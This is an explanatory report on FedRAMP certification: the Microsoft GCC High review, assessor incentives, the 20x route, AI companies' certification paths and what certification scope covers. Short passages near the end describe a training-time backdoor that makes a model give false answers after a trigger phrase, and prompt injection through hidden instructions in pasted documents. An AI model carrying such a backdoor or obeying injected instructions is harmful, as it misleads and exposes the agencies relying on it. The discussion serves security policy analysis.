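According to Dudley and Burke, Microsoft balked for years at a request for diagrams for GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. The Justice Department reviewed GCC High, approved it for its own use in early 2020 and deployed it across the department. FedRAMP began its own review that April.

The reviewers wanted to see how data moves between servers in GCC High and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without that, they could not tell whether an intruder might intercept unencrypted data. They asked for diagrams of each service, and when Microsoft said that was too difficult, they suggested starting with email alone. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where along the route the data was encrypted. Former reviewers told Dudley and Burke that Amazon and Google routinely provided this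 kind of detail.

In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. By then, FedRAMP's staff had spent 480 hours on it, about twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. Conrad told the company it would have to start again if it still wanted approval.

At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took Microsoft's side and criticized FedRAMP's work. Waterman became director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services, email and Teams. It found "fundamental" problems, including with scanning for flaws and fixing them on time, and reported a "lack of confidence" in its ability to judge the system's overall security.

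FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning agencies about unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect the agencies that already used the product, and called approval with conditions a "better value".

By then, other agencies and defense contractors had followed the Justice Department in adopting GCC High, and some contractors worried that they would be breaking Pentagon rules if FedRAMP turned it down. The Justice Department could not easily move off a system it had rolled out to everyone. Rogers also had a personal stake, having signed the original approval. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and told ProPublica that there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and the decisions on GCC High.

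Microsoft disputes much of this account. John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, called the requests for diagrams a "rock fetching exercise" because FedRAMP had no standard for how to draw them. He conceded that something was always missing from what Microsoft sent. Microsoft said that it found other ways to share the information, that FedRAMP never passed on the 2024 team's criticisms, and that it has met the conditions of its approval. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves.

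Several of the former reviewers spoke anonymously and had been on the losing side of an argument. But Dudley and Burke also had meeting minutes and the team's written summary. When they read out the summary's findings, Bergin described them as "pretty damning."

The decision can reasonably be defended. A refusal would not have removed GCC High from any agency, since agencies had been using it on their own authority for almost five years, and the conditions at least gave FedRAMP some continuing hold over Microsoft. But agencies got a certified product that its reviewers could not vouch for. In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain its government systems, which the department's rules prohibited. Microsoft, which has since stopped the practice, says it had told the department about it before 2020, although not in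 the written security plan.

### Who does the checking?

Cloud companies hire and pay the outside assessors who examine them, so an assessor that upsets its client may lose the work to a more agreeable firm. FedRAMP acknowledged the problem by encouraging assessors to pass on privately what they were unwilling to put in a report. A former reviewer told Dudley and Burke that two firms did so in 2020. The firms, Coalfire and its successor, Kratos, reportedly admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft.

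Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective action plan. GSA says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that assessors with doubts should put them in a formal finding. FedRAMP's need for a private channel suggests that assessors were not already doing that.

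Bergin pointed out that FedRAMP decides which firms may act as assessors, so if it does not trust their conclusions, it should arguably raise that with them and not with the company they assessed. But if FedRAMP had simply accepted their reports on GCC High, nobody in the program would have discovered how little the assessors had been able to see.

Outsiders also know little about what companies pay for these assessments. In February 2026, after public comments, FedRAMP dropped a plan to collect and publish assessors' prices (FedRAMP 2026). A very low price might have prompted questions, though prices alone would not show whether an assessor had been lenient with a client.

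FedRAMP has few staff of its own to make up for weak assessments. After cuts under the Trump administration, it had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million a year when Dudley and Burke published their investigation in March 2026. The July inbox test included 662 services, which works out to about 28 services per employee and roughly $15,000 a year per service. With so few staff, another review on the scale of Microsoft's would take a noticeable share of the program's time. The agencies that are supposed to make the final decision often lack the staff for a thorough review too.

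The program has begun to rebuild its staff. FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) advertised jobs for cloud security engineers, and the program has set up a service in which specialists join for two-year terms. Waterman's LinkedIn post was partly about how hard it is to recruit. Waterman called federal hiring "terribly broken" and complained that the veterans' preference could keep the office from considering anybody else.

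### Can automated evidence make up for this?

20x is FedRAMP's main answer to these problems. Its automated evidence can show continuously whether, for example, every server is up to date. Faking such reports for months would be harder than staging a demonstration for an afternoon, as prosecutors say Hillmer did. Software can also read the reports, so a small staff can keep track of many more services. The inbox tests are a modest example, since FedRAMP automated much of the work of contacting more than 600 services and collecting their answers.

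FedRAMP also argues that its old requirements discouraged companies from doing better. If a rule required a task every 30 days, providers aimed for 30 days in the federal product, even where they did it daily for commercial customers. FedRAMP found that almost nobody tried to exceed the minimum. In the 2026 rules, it removed most of these fixed values from Rev5 too and told providers to set and document their own under NIST's rules. Whether that raises standards depends on someone objecting when a provider chooses a value that is too lax.

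The provider still produces the evidence. It decides what its systems measure, and it pays any assessor it uses. In Microsoft's case, the reviewers lacked a map of where the data went. Two people who had worked on Microsoft's government cloud services told Dudley and Burke that the company's own engineers had struggled to map the data's paths. An automated check can confirm that encryption is on at every point the company monitors, but it can't reveal a path that the company left out of its monitoring.

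Even with automation, FedRAMP also has to decide what to do about a bad result. It reached its harshest conclusions about GCC High before it approved the product, so more evidence would not necessarily have changed the decision. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), which opened 20x to all providers, promised "speed, clarity, and scalability". Those qualities are useful in a program with a long backlog, but they do not show that FedRAMP is willing to reject a product.

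It is too early to settle the argument from experience. Perplexity's full Class C certification under 20x, the first of its kind, is a month old. Microsoft still has to use Rev5 because it runs its own infrastructure, so the new route has not yet been tested on the kind of supplier that caused so much trouble under the old one.

### Would FedRAMP revoke a large supplier's certification?

Waterman, FedRAMP's director, has talked as if the program would act against providers that do not comply. In July, Waterman warned companies that patch too slowly and, according to SC Media, expected providers to deal with serious internet-facing flaws within two to four days and to bring their security and engineering teams together to do so. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* states that providers that do not adjust "will lose their FedRAMP Certification!"

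If applied literally, that standard could catch the biggest suppliers first, because they have the most software to fix. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, according to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished in August. A manager told colleagues that the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. Microsoft was looking for these flaws in its own code, so they do not show that it broke any federal deadline, but they suggest how a company with enormous resources could end up pleading for more time.

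FedRAMP seems unlikely to cut off such a company. When Waterman was director, FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High because too many agencies already relied on it. Revoking that approval now would disrupt the same agencies, plus any that have signed up since. Microsoft and the agencies would know this in any negotiation, and the agencies could again take Microsoft's side.

The threat is much more believable when agencies can replace the provider. They can probably replace most AI companies for now, since several sell broadly similar chat services, though cheap or free offers could make agencies dependent on one of them. Against a large supplier, FedRAMP can more easily use penalties short of revocation, such as a public "In Remediation" label or a warning to every agency, which embarrass the company without taking anything away from its customers. The fraud laws can also penalize a large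 company without interrupting its service, but only if it has lied.

The 2026 rules do make leniency harder to hide. In the GCC High case, FedRAMP could deliberate privately about one product, with no deadline for a decision. It has now publicly committed to revoking the certification of every service that is not following the vulnerability rules after March 7, 2027. If a major supplier is still not following them on that date, FedRAMP will have to revoke its certification, extend the deadline, or explain why one company gets an exception.

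## How do AI companies sell through FedRAMP, and do their other customers benefit?

Until recently, AI developers held almost no FedRAMP certifications of their own that could be revoked. FedScoop reported that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI typically had to reach agencies through cloud providers that the government had already reviewed. They can still sell that way, by offering a model inside a certified cloud run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Since FedRAMP opened the 20x route in 2025, they can also realistically get their own products certified.

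### Selling through another company's cloud

An agency can get Anthropic's model Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon service that runs AI models for customers. Officials' questions go to Amazon's servers, where a copy of Claude answers them, and the agency pays Amazon. Because Amazon holds the FedRAMP certification, it has to document the security controls, pay the assessor, patch the machines on time and answer FedRAMP's emergency messages.

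The developer has to do little on this route beyond supplying the model. Anthropic tells public sector customers that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, whereas AI models are "software components, not cloud services", and that customers rely on the hosting platform for compliance. Anthropic's first models on Bedrock for FedRAMP High work were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. By September 2026 Amazon was offering Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, in its government cloud, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026).

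Google both develops its own AI models and hosts other companies' models. Gupta and Rison (2025), in *Vertex AI Search and Generative AI on Vertex AI achieve FedRAMP High*, announced that Google's platform for building AI applications had reached the high level, days after Google's Gemini assistant did. Agencies can also use Claude on this platform. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, agencies can install and manage ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT, in their own accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

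Anthropic also has an arrangement that falls between the two routes. Its chat application for agencies, Claude for Government, has FedRAMP High approval through a Palantir cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government*. BigDATAwire reported that Anthropic had joined FedStart, a Palantir program that lets other companies run their software inside Palantir's accredited environment. Anthropic designs the application and can sell it directly, but the product's approval depends on Palantir keeping its certification.

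### Certifying a product of one's own

A company that wants its own certification has to do the work that Amazon or Palantir would otherwise do. Under 20x, that work centers on Key Security Indicators, the security outcomes a provider must show it achieves. OpenAI (2026) said its security and engineering teams implemented the indicators, collected and validated evidence, prepared assessment materials and went through several rounds of review.

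Class C certification has no fixed expiry date, but the provider must continue to meet the requirements. It has to keep checking each indicator with at least two automated methods, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). From January 1, 2027, an independent assessor must also review every indicator at least once a year. OpenAI expects to go through FedRAMP's process for significant changes as it adds features to its federal version.

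The older Rev5 route looks slower. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is seeking high-level certification with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. It must meet more than 400 security controls, and the accounting firm Schellman estimates that the process could take a couple of years, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. OpenAI reached the moderate level under 20x just under eight months after FedRAMP put it on a priority list. This comparison favors 20x because the moderate level is less demanding and OpenAI had extra help.

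In return, the company can sell agencies a managed product without going through a cloud host, and can offer them all the same security file. FedRAMP can also deal with the company directly. For example, it can send OpenAI an emergency instruction about ChatGPT and threaten its certification if nobody replies. For Claude on Bedrock, FedRAMP would normally deal with Amazon.

### How AI moved up the queue

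In 2024, FedRAMP published a framework for prioritizing emerging technologies. It removed the framework's page on January 28, 2025, citing President Trump's order rescinding earlier executive orders. Agencies then had no published AI criteria for almost seven months.

On August 12, 2025, the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the technology chiefs of federal agencies, wrote to the FedRAMP Board. It "urgently requested" priority for chat services that federal workers would use routinely, according to GSA. Six days later, FedRAMP (2025) published new criteria. A service had to meet all five:

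- It has features that large organizations expect, including single sign-on, automated management of user accounts, permissions based on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
- It keeps customers' data separate and protected. If a model is trained on a customer's data, nothing from that training may leave the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the council of technology chiefs specifically recommends it.
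- Agencies can buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalog of negotiated contracts.
- The company can meet the 20x requirements within two months of being accepted.

The second criterion usefully protects agencies, because an official's draft policy should not appear in an answer to someone else. The other four concern office features, demand and readiness to sell. A company could meet all five without telling FedRAMP what its model can do or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities.

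GSA presented the change as a way to speed up AI adoption across government, and Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its purchasing arm, tied it to the president's AI Action Plan. Companies that could sign up agencies quickly also had an advantage under the demand criterion. FedScoop's sources thought AI companies were making nearly free offers at the time partly to push agencies toward faster approvals.

Companies on the list could apply outside the normal submission windows. FedRAMP gave them extra help before they applied, and the FedRAMP Board helped them win over agencies afterward. GSA acknowledged that the focus on AI would delay some of FedRAMP's other projects.

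ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organizations, joined the list first, on September 2, 2025. OpenAI planned to finish certification at the low level by early November but finished about two months late. A government shutdown from October 1 to November 12 probably caused part of the delay. That November, GSA (2025) announced a purchasing agreement with Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine and was then one of only two services with priority.

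### Where each company stood in December 2026

| Company | Certification of its own | Other ways to reach agencies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform: 20x pilot, Class C | ChatGPT Gov, in an agency's own Azure account |
| Perplexity | Enterprise and API Platform: full 20x, Class C | Not needed for this product |
| Google | Gemini for Government: 20x pilot, Class B | Gemini in Workspace and on Vertex AI, both at the high level |
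| Anthropic | None yet; Claude Enterprise is in process under 20x | Claude for Government through Palantir, and Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds, all at the high level |
| xAI | None yet; Grok is in process at the high level | Some agencies already use Grok |

FedRAMP lists ChatGPT as certified at Class C from January 9, 2026, but OpenAI did not announce its moderate-level approval until April 27. The January date probably marks an earlier approval at the low level. Perplexity followed the same progression. An older copy of FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* lists it at Class B from February 1, and EconoTimes reports that it has been at Class C since October 28.

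OpenAI and Google hold pilot certifications, which they earned before FedRAMP finished its 2026 rules. Since October 21, the Marketplace has marked such products so that buyers can distinguish them from fully certified ones. Perplexity has a full certification, but its platform uses other companies' language models, so its certification is weak evidence about the security of the companies that train those models.

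Some Gemini products reached FedRAMP's high level in March 2025, but the FedRAMP entry for *Gemini for Government* shows only a Class B certification, with two agency authorizations. An official who read only that entry might wrongly conclude that Google was behind OpenAI.

Anthropic appears to have lost little by having no certification of its own. It claims in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that about 500 federal, state and local government organizations use Claude, and that use across civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. That growth came despite a legal fight with the Pentagon, still going on in late October, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Anthropic expects Claude Enterprise to qualify at the moderate level, but FedRAMP lists it as not yet certified, with no agency authorizations.

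An entry that appears to be Grok's has been listed in the FedRAMP Marketplace as in process with an agency since April 10, 2026. FedScoop found that the Departments of Health and Human Services and the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management were already using Grok to varying degrees that month, so the lack of a certification has not kept it out of government. Certification would not address the main complaints about Grok either, because it concerns whether intruders can get into xAI's servers. More than 30 civic groups had asked OMB to bar Grok over its racist, false and sexually exploitative output.

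The Marketplace is a poor guide to how many people use these products. It lists one agency authorization for ChatGPT and three for Perplexity. According to Will, FedRAMP said in November that agencies were using the pilot products widely but that it lacked the data to show this. 20x is also still a small part of the program, accounting for 37 of the 557 certified services FedRAMP counted that month.

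### Do federal and commercial customers share a system?

If companies secured one product for everybody, as Young hoped, a hospital or a bank using the same AI service would benefit from federal rules without having to ask. This depends on certification improving security, which some experts doubt. Tony Sager, a computer scientist who worked at the National Security Agency for over thirty years, told Dudley and Burke that the approval of Microsoft's GCC High was "security theater."

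OpenAI's certified product is only partly the same as the one it sells to businesses. OpenAI calls it a "configuration" of ChatGPT Enterprise, so much of the software is presumably the same. But an agency can't convert its existing workspace; it has to start a new one and have its users moved there. Software that sends requests to OpenAI's models must use a separate government address. OpenAI also restricts access to the federal version more tightly than access to the ordinary business version.

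Federal users get less in some respects. In the browser they have only the basic chat mode, and web search uses stored copies of pages, so an answer may be out of date. Those who use OpenAI's coding tool from the command line must install only version 0.143.0-alpha.38. If a later release fixed a security flaw, they would apparently have to wait for OpenAI to change its instructions before installing it.

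Claude for Government is more clearly separate from the commercial product. Anthropic keeps it logically isolated from commercial customers and hosts it on a partner's infrastructure, while Claude Enterprise runs on Anthropic's own. A three-day deadline to patch the servers behind Claude for Government would therefore not directly benefit a bank that uses Claude Enterprise. Anthropic says that new features often reach the government version soon after the business one, although some need another compliance review and some may never arrive. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was still in public testing in the government version in July 2026 and became generally available there on September 30.

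Anthropic's pending application could change this. If FedRAMP certifies Claude Enterprise as it now runs, FedRAMP's rules will also apply to machines that commercial customers use. Anthropic says the application would bring "the same innovative technology available commercially" to the government, which suggests that the certification would cover the existing commercial service. But ChatGPT Enterprise is also certified under its commercial name, and its federal users still got separate workspaces.

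Perplexity may already be close to what Young had in mind. Its *Getting started with FedRAMP 20x Secure Configuration* tells administrators to turn on single sign-on, limit public sharing and allow only approved connections to other software, all through the normal Enterprise account settings. Federal users can also search the live web. These details suggest, but don't prove, that agencies and businesses use the same service. Even if they do, a business benefits from these settings only if its own administrator turns them on.

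Cloud hosts also differ in how they separate government work. On Amazon's cloud, Claude reaches FedRAMP's high level in GovCloud, a set of data centers that Amazon keeps apart for government work. Google instead uses Assured Workloads, a service that places restrictions on a customer's section of its ordinary cloud. Google's approach makes other customers more likely to share improved infrastructure, but it separates agencies from them less cleanly than Amazon's does.

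Separate government versions seem common outside AI too. Of the 72 services on FedRAMP's list of recent additions in early November 2026, 24 had "Government," "Gov" or "Federal" in their names. This probably undercounts the separate versions, since it would miss ChatGPT Enterprise, whose name includes none of those words.

Companies have good reasons to separate their federal customers from their commercial ones. A smaller system is easier to document and assess, and a company can change its commercial product without checking whether it has to notify FedRAMP. Agencies with sensitive data may also prefer not to share servers with other customers. But the more separate the two systems are, the more commercial customers depend on the company choosing to apply what it learned to their system. It will probably copy a fix to shared code, since it has little reason to leave a known flaw in one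 version. It has much less reason to extend expensive monitoring or tighter limits on staff access to customers who haven't asked for them.

### Does CISA's catalog speed up patching elsewhere?

Wider effects are easier to look for in patching, because CISA publishes its catalog of exploited flaws for anyone to use. A company that has never sold to the government can check the catalog to decide which flaws to fix first.

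The firm Bitsight rates organizations' security by scanning their internet-facing systems. It reported in 2024 that organizations around the world took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the catalog and 621 days to fix other flaws.

That is a large difference, but not all of it can be attributed to the catalog. CISA lists a flaw because attackers are using it, and such flaws also get news coverage, warnings from the software maker and attention from security teams. Many companies would have hurried to fix them even if CISA had published nothing. A fairer test would compare flaws that attackers began using at about the same time but that CISA listed on different dates, and check whether patching sped up after each listing.

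Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of their cataloged flaws once patches were available. This figure may be so much lower than Bitsight's partly because it came from vulnerability-management data, which covers organizations that were already tracking their flaws. Both figures are far above the deadlines of three or 14 days that agencies now face, though they date from before CISA set those deadlines. On this evidence, the catalog may well help private companies decide what to fix first, but they were not working to the government's timetable.

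### How Microsoft's customers got better security logs

The clearest case of a federal problem helping everyone else came from a 2023 breach, not from FedRAMP or a CISA directive. Hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at about 25 organizations, including the State and Commerce Departments. The State Department noticed the intrusion that June because it paid for a premium service that recorded when somebody opened a message. Customers on Microsoft's standard plan did not get those records, so they might have had no way to detect the same kind of intrusion.

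Microsoft was heavily criticized for charging extra for information that customers needed to detect a failure of its own security. In July 2023, after discussions with CISA, Microsoft announced that it would give standard customers around the world more detailed logs at no extra charge. It also doubled how long it kept their logs by default, from 90 days to 180. In February 2024, CISA announced that the expanded logs were available to all agencies using Microsoft's audit service, whichever license they had.

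CISA had no power to order this change, but the government was a very large customer and could point to an embarrassing breach. Microsoft had also already built the feature, so it could extend it without redesigning anything. Because the change applied to the standard plan, small businesses that knew nothing about FedRAMP got better logs too.

The same approach could work on AI companies that already offer a protection to only some customers. Perplexity, for example, advises federal administrators to turn on audit logging "where available". An agency could ask for those logs to be included in every paid account, not just its own. It would have a harder time getting a protection the company had not yet built. Timing may also matter, since Microsoft agreed only after hackers had read the government's email.

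## What does certification examine at an AI company, and what does it leave out?

FedRAMP certifies a cloud service, which is only part of what an AI company runs. The company also has clusters that train its models, a master copy of each model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and research models that no customer can use. One rule about scope mostly determines how much of this FedRAMP examines.

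### The test for what is in scope

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include everything that is likely to handle federal customer data, or that is "likely to impact" whether this data stays confidential, unaltered and available. Anything else stays outside the certification. The same test applies to Rev5 and 20x.

FedRAMP (2026) defines federal customer data as whatever an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. The definition excludes account details, usage statistics and similar records that the provider generates, although an agency's contract may protect those too. "Handling" data means doing anything with it, from storing it to deleting it. A provider may have to include people and written policies as well as machines. "Likely" means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", which is very open to interpretation.

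The provider decides where the boundary goes and documents it. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, says FedRAMP never finished its earlier draft guidance on boundaries because people could not agree on how much protection different types of data needed. An assessor or FedRAMP can challenge the provider's choice, but only if they know enough about the provider's other systems to notice that something is missing.

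This version of the rule applies to existing 20x certifications from January 1, 2027, with a grace period until the provider's next independent assessment. OpenAI received its pilot certification under an earlier version. The public can work out what the 2026 rule would require of a company like OpenAI, but can't easily check what OpenAI included in the scope of its certification, because the company offers its scope document to agencies through an online portal.

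### Six indicators and the evidence for them

Within that scope, a 20x provider has to meet FedRAMP's indicators. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of them, on subjects from staff training to backups. None mentions AI models, prompts or weights. FedRAMP sets the outcomes and leaves providers a lot of choice about how to prove them, so the evidence in this table is illustrative:

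| Indicator | What the provider must do | Evidence it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring Least Privilege | Let each user and device reach only what it needs | A current list, taken from the access system, of every employee who can open customers' chats |
| Restricting Network Traffic | Limit the traffic that machines send and receive | The network settings of the servers that run the model |
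| Securing Information | Encrypt information, or otherwise protect it from unwanted access or changes | Encryption settings for saved chats and for traffic between servers |
| Validating Resource Integrity | Use cryptography to check that nobody has altered machines or software | A digital fingerprint of the model file on each server that matches the approved version |
| Logging Changes | Log and monitor modifications to the service | A record of who installed a new model, and when |
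| Monitoring Supply Chain Risk | Automatically watch for flaws in other companies' software | Alerts from a monitoring service, or contracts that oblige suppliers to report flaws |

The provider keeps a Security Decision Record, which replaces the long security plan of the older process. For each requirement, the provider records what it did and why, what risk remains for customers, and what the assessors found. Where FedRAMP calls for "deterministic telemetry", the provider must supply facts that are collected directly from the system and that somebody else could reproduce. It may not use generative AI to produce them.

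FedRAMP 20x providers must also check the condition of their machines at least once every three days, according to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). FedRAMP expects assessors to test a provider's explanations with their own research and technical review, and to report disagreements plainly.

Although FedRAMP wrote these indicators for cloud services in general, some also protect AI models. For example, if an intruder replaced the model on a certified server with a doctored copy, the integrity check should detect the swap.

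### A document pasted into a chat service

Suppose a federal employee pastes a draft contract into a certified chat service and asks for a summary. The draft is now federal customer data, and the scope test applies to everything it passes through:

| Part of the service | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The web application that receives the draft | Yes | It handles the text |
| A chat app installed on the employee's phone | Usually not | FedRAMP excludes installed software that the provider doesn't fully manage |
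| The login system | Yes | Anyone who controls it could open the employee's chats |
| The servers running the model, with their copy of the weights | Yes | They process the text, and altered weights could corrupt the summary |
| Saved chats and backups | Yes | They contain the text |
| Logs that include the text | Yes | They contain it too |
| Logs of times, error codes and usage totals | Usually not | The provider generated this information |
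| Support staff who can read chats | Yes | FedRAMP counts people as well as machines |
| An outside search company that receives part of the text | Yes, as an outside supplier | It handles federal data |
| A billing company that receives only usage totals | Usually not | It neither handles the text nor is likely to affect it |

Some logs are harder to classify than the table suggests. A log might contain none of the employee's text but record a login token, a temporary code that keeps a user signed in. Anyone who stole the token could open the chat, so the log belongs in scope. FedRAMP applies the same test to metadata as to everything else, so a provider can't exclude a log just by calling its contents metadata.

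The provider must document how it uses an outside supplier, why it needs the supplier, and how it reduces the risk to federal data, but it does not have to have the supplier's whole business assessed. Since November 2, 2026, FedRAMP has listed these suppliers on each product's marketplace page and separated the certified ones from the rest. An agency could therefore check whether a search company that receives its employees' queries has its own certification.

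FedRAMP's definition covers what the agency supplies, but the model wrote the summary, so the wording doesn't clearly cover it. This gap probably makes little difference in practice, because the same servers handle both the contract and the summary, and a provider would be foolish to protect only the contract.

### Training clusters, weights and research models

If a company trains its models on what federal employees type, the training cluster handles federal data and is in scope. Most of the difficulty arises when the company doesn't train on that data, and the cluster is in scope only if it is "likely to impact" federal data some other way.

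There is a decent argument that the security of a company's federal service depends on the security of its training. Someone who tampered with the training could teach a model to behave normally until it reads a certain phrase, and then give false answers. The company would install that model on its federal servers without knowing. Software companies face a similar problem with the machines that turn source code into finished programs, because an intruder there can corrupt every copy.

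A provider could also argue that its training cluster belongs outside the FedRAMP boundary, because most of what happens there never reaches a customer. The company may run thousands of experiments and release one model, after testing it and recording its digital fingerprint. The provider could say that with these checks, tampering is possible but not "likely" to affect federal data. FedRAMP also wants providers to draw their boundaries narrowly enough to avoid "unnecessary review". The argument seems reasonable for the cluster as a whole, but it is weaker for the machines that prepare the final model for release, where tampering would have the most direct route to federal users.

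FedRAMP's unusual definition of "third-party" covers any resource that is not entirely within the provider's scope, apparently even one the provider owns. As a compromise, an AI company could treat its own training cluster as an outside supplier and describe how it guards against receiving a corrupted model from the cluster. FedRAMP would get some documentation, but no assessor would have to inspect it.

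If a spy only copies the master copy of the weights, the company may have lost its most valuable asset, but no agency has lost any data and the chat service still works, so the theft has no effect that counts under FedRAMP's test. If the spy alters the master copy, the company might install the altered version on its federal servers, which could affect federal data. The company could guard against this by checking each copy before using it, but those checks would not prevent theft.

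The copy of the model weights on the certified servers is better protected. The Securing Information indicator applies to information generally, so it should cover the weights as well as the agency's documents. But the company probably keeps identical copies on commercial servers and research machines outside the assessment, and a thief who needs only one will presumably take whichever is easiest to steal.

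An unreleased research model would normally be out of scope, because it handles no federal data and agencies cannot use it. But if it shares a network, login system or password store that the certified service depends on, that shared system is in scope. The research model may be too, depending on how likely it is to do damage through the shared system. This is hard to judge while the company is still measuring the model's abilities, and the scope rule has no examples that would help.

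Staff access follows the same pattern. An engineer who can install a new model on the federal servers is in scope, and the company has to limit and review that access. A researcher who can copy the master weights but can't access the federal service is probably out of scope, even though the researcher could do the company far more harm. If one employee can do both, FedRAMP's rules clearly cover what the employee can do to the federal service, but probably not copying the weights somewhere else.

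A company could voluntarily tell agencies how it protects its weights. FedRAMP lets providers add a supplement about systems outside the certification, as long as they clearly mark those systems as uncertified.

### Does anything cover what the model does?

FedRAMP's rules cover some kinds of model behavior if the behavior endangers federal data, and prompt injection is the best example. FedRAMP's definition of a vulnerability includes "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat security controls. A model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document seems to qualify, and the provider would then have to assess the weakness and reduce the risk.

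Ordinary security measures can limit the damage from hidden instructions. If a chat service has no access to an employee's mailbox, no hidden instruction can make it leak the mail. Preventing the model from following such an instruction is harder. FedRAMP links three of its indicators to SI-10, a NIST control on checking input. A web form can reject a date containing letters, but no such simple check will find a malicious instruction in a 40-page contract.

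None of the indicators requires the provider to measure how often these attacks succeed against its model. A provider without a complete fix could record the problem as an "accepted vulnerability", FedRAMP's term for a vulnerability the provider does not intend to fix fully. Agencies would then have a chance to learn about the weakness, but two services could both be certified even if attacks succeeded much more often against one than the other.

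Dangerous capabilities are further from FedRAMP's concerns. A model that is good at breaking into other people's computers is not, for that reason alone, a weakness in the service that runs it. The government dealt with that question separately from FedRAMP certification for GPT-5.6, a family of OpenAI models called Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 under restrictions in late June 2026 and said that its hacking abilities fell short of the "critical" level in the company's own safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The same article said that the president's June executive order gave the administration until August to set up a classified process for assessing such abilities. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release in early July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

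### Replacing a model with a stronger one

AI companies replace their models every few months, so a certification that covered only the models that existed at the assessment would be of little use. Providers used to need government approval for significant changes, but in February 2026 FedRAMP allowed them to make such changes and notify the government instead. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) called the old requirement one of the biggest reasons companies had built separate versions for government.

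How much notice a provider must give depends on the type of change, under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026):

| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies and FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Starting to train on federal data, or adding an outside AI service that changes how the provider uses the data | 30 business days before starting, again 10 business days before, and again afterwards |
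| Certification class change | Moving from Class B to Class C | A new assessment |

The adaptive example doesn't distinguish between a slightly better model and a far more powerful one. A provider that relies on it can add either and then wait up to two weeks to tell agencies. FedRAMP's older guide, *Significant Changes*, gives the same example, so FedRAMP had thought about models before it wrote the 2026 rules.

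An agency worried about a new model could argue that the change counts as transformative, FedRAMP's label for changes that bring substantial new security risks and are likely to alter earlier judgments about risk. Replacing a model that answered questions with one that can work unsupervised for hours in an employee's other software might well qualify, especially if the provider gives the new model new permissions. But the provider decides first, and it can cite FedRAMP's own example in its defense. It has to keep a record of its reasoning, which FedRAMP can demand to see.

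In its notice, the provider must explain the change, its effect on customers and any new risks it has found, and attach an analysis of the effect on the business or on security. The notice doesn't have to include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. FedRAMP can make a provider delay changes or get approval first, but only as a condition of a corrective action plan or some other agreement.

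Agencies do benefit from this flexibility. Waiting thirty business days, or about six weeks, for every new model would often leave federal employees using an older model than the public. Newer models may also be harder to trick with prompt injection, in which case the delay would make agencies less secure.

### NIST's unfinished controls for AI

NIST is working on security controls for AI, called overlays, each of which selects controls from its general catalog, SP 800-53, and adapts them to a particular use. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) describes a main document and four volumes. Three of the volumes cover predictive AI, generative AI, and AI agents. The other is for companies that develop AI, and it comes closest to filling the gap in FedRAMP's rules.

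The developer volume might also connect security and safety. On its page about that volume, NIST (2025) suggested mapping the practices in its draft guidance for developers on managing the risk of powerful models being misused to the security controls in its catalog. It had not yet published the mapping.

In January 2026, NIST planned to publish drafts of the main document and the predictive AI volume by the end of June. The others would follow during 2026 and 2027, and NIST would finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. At the end of May, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), the project's web page, listed no overlays and only one publication, a 2025 classification of attacks on AI systems.

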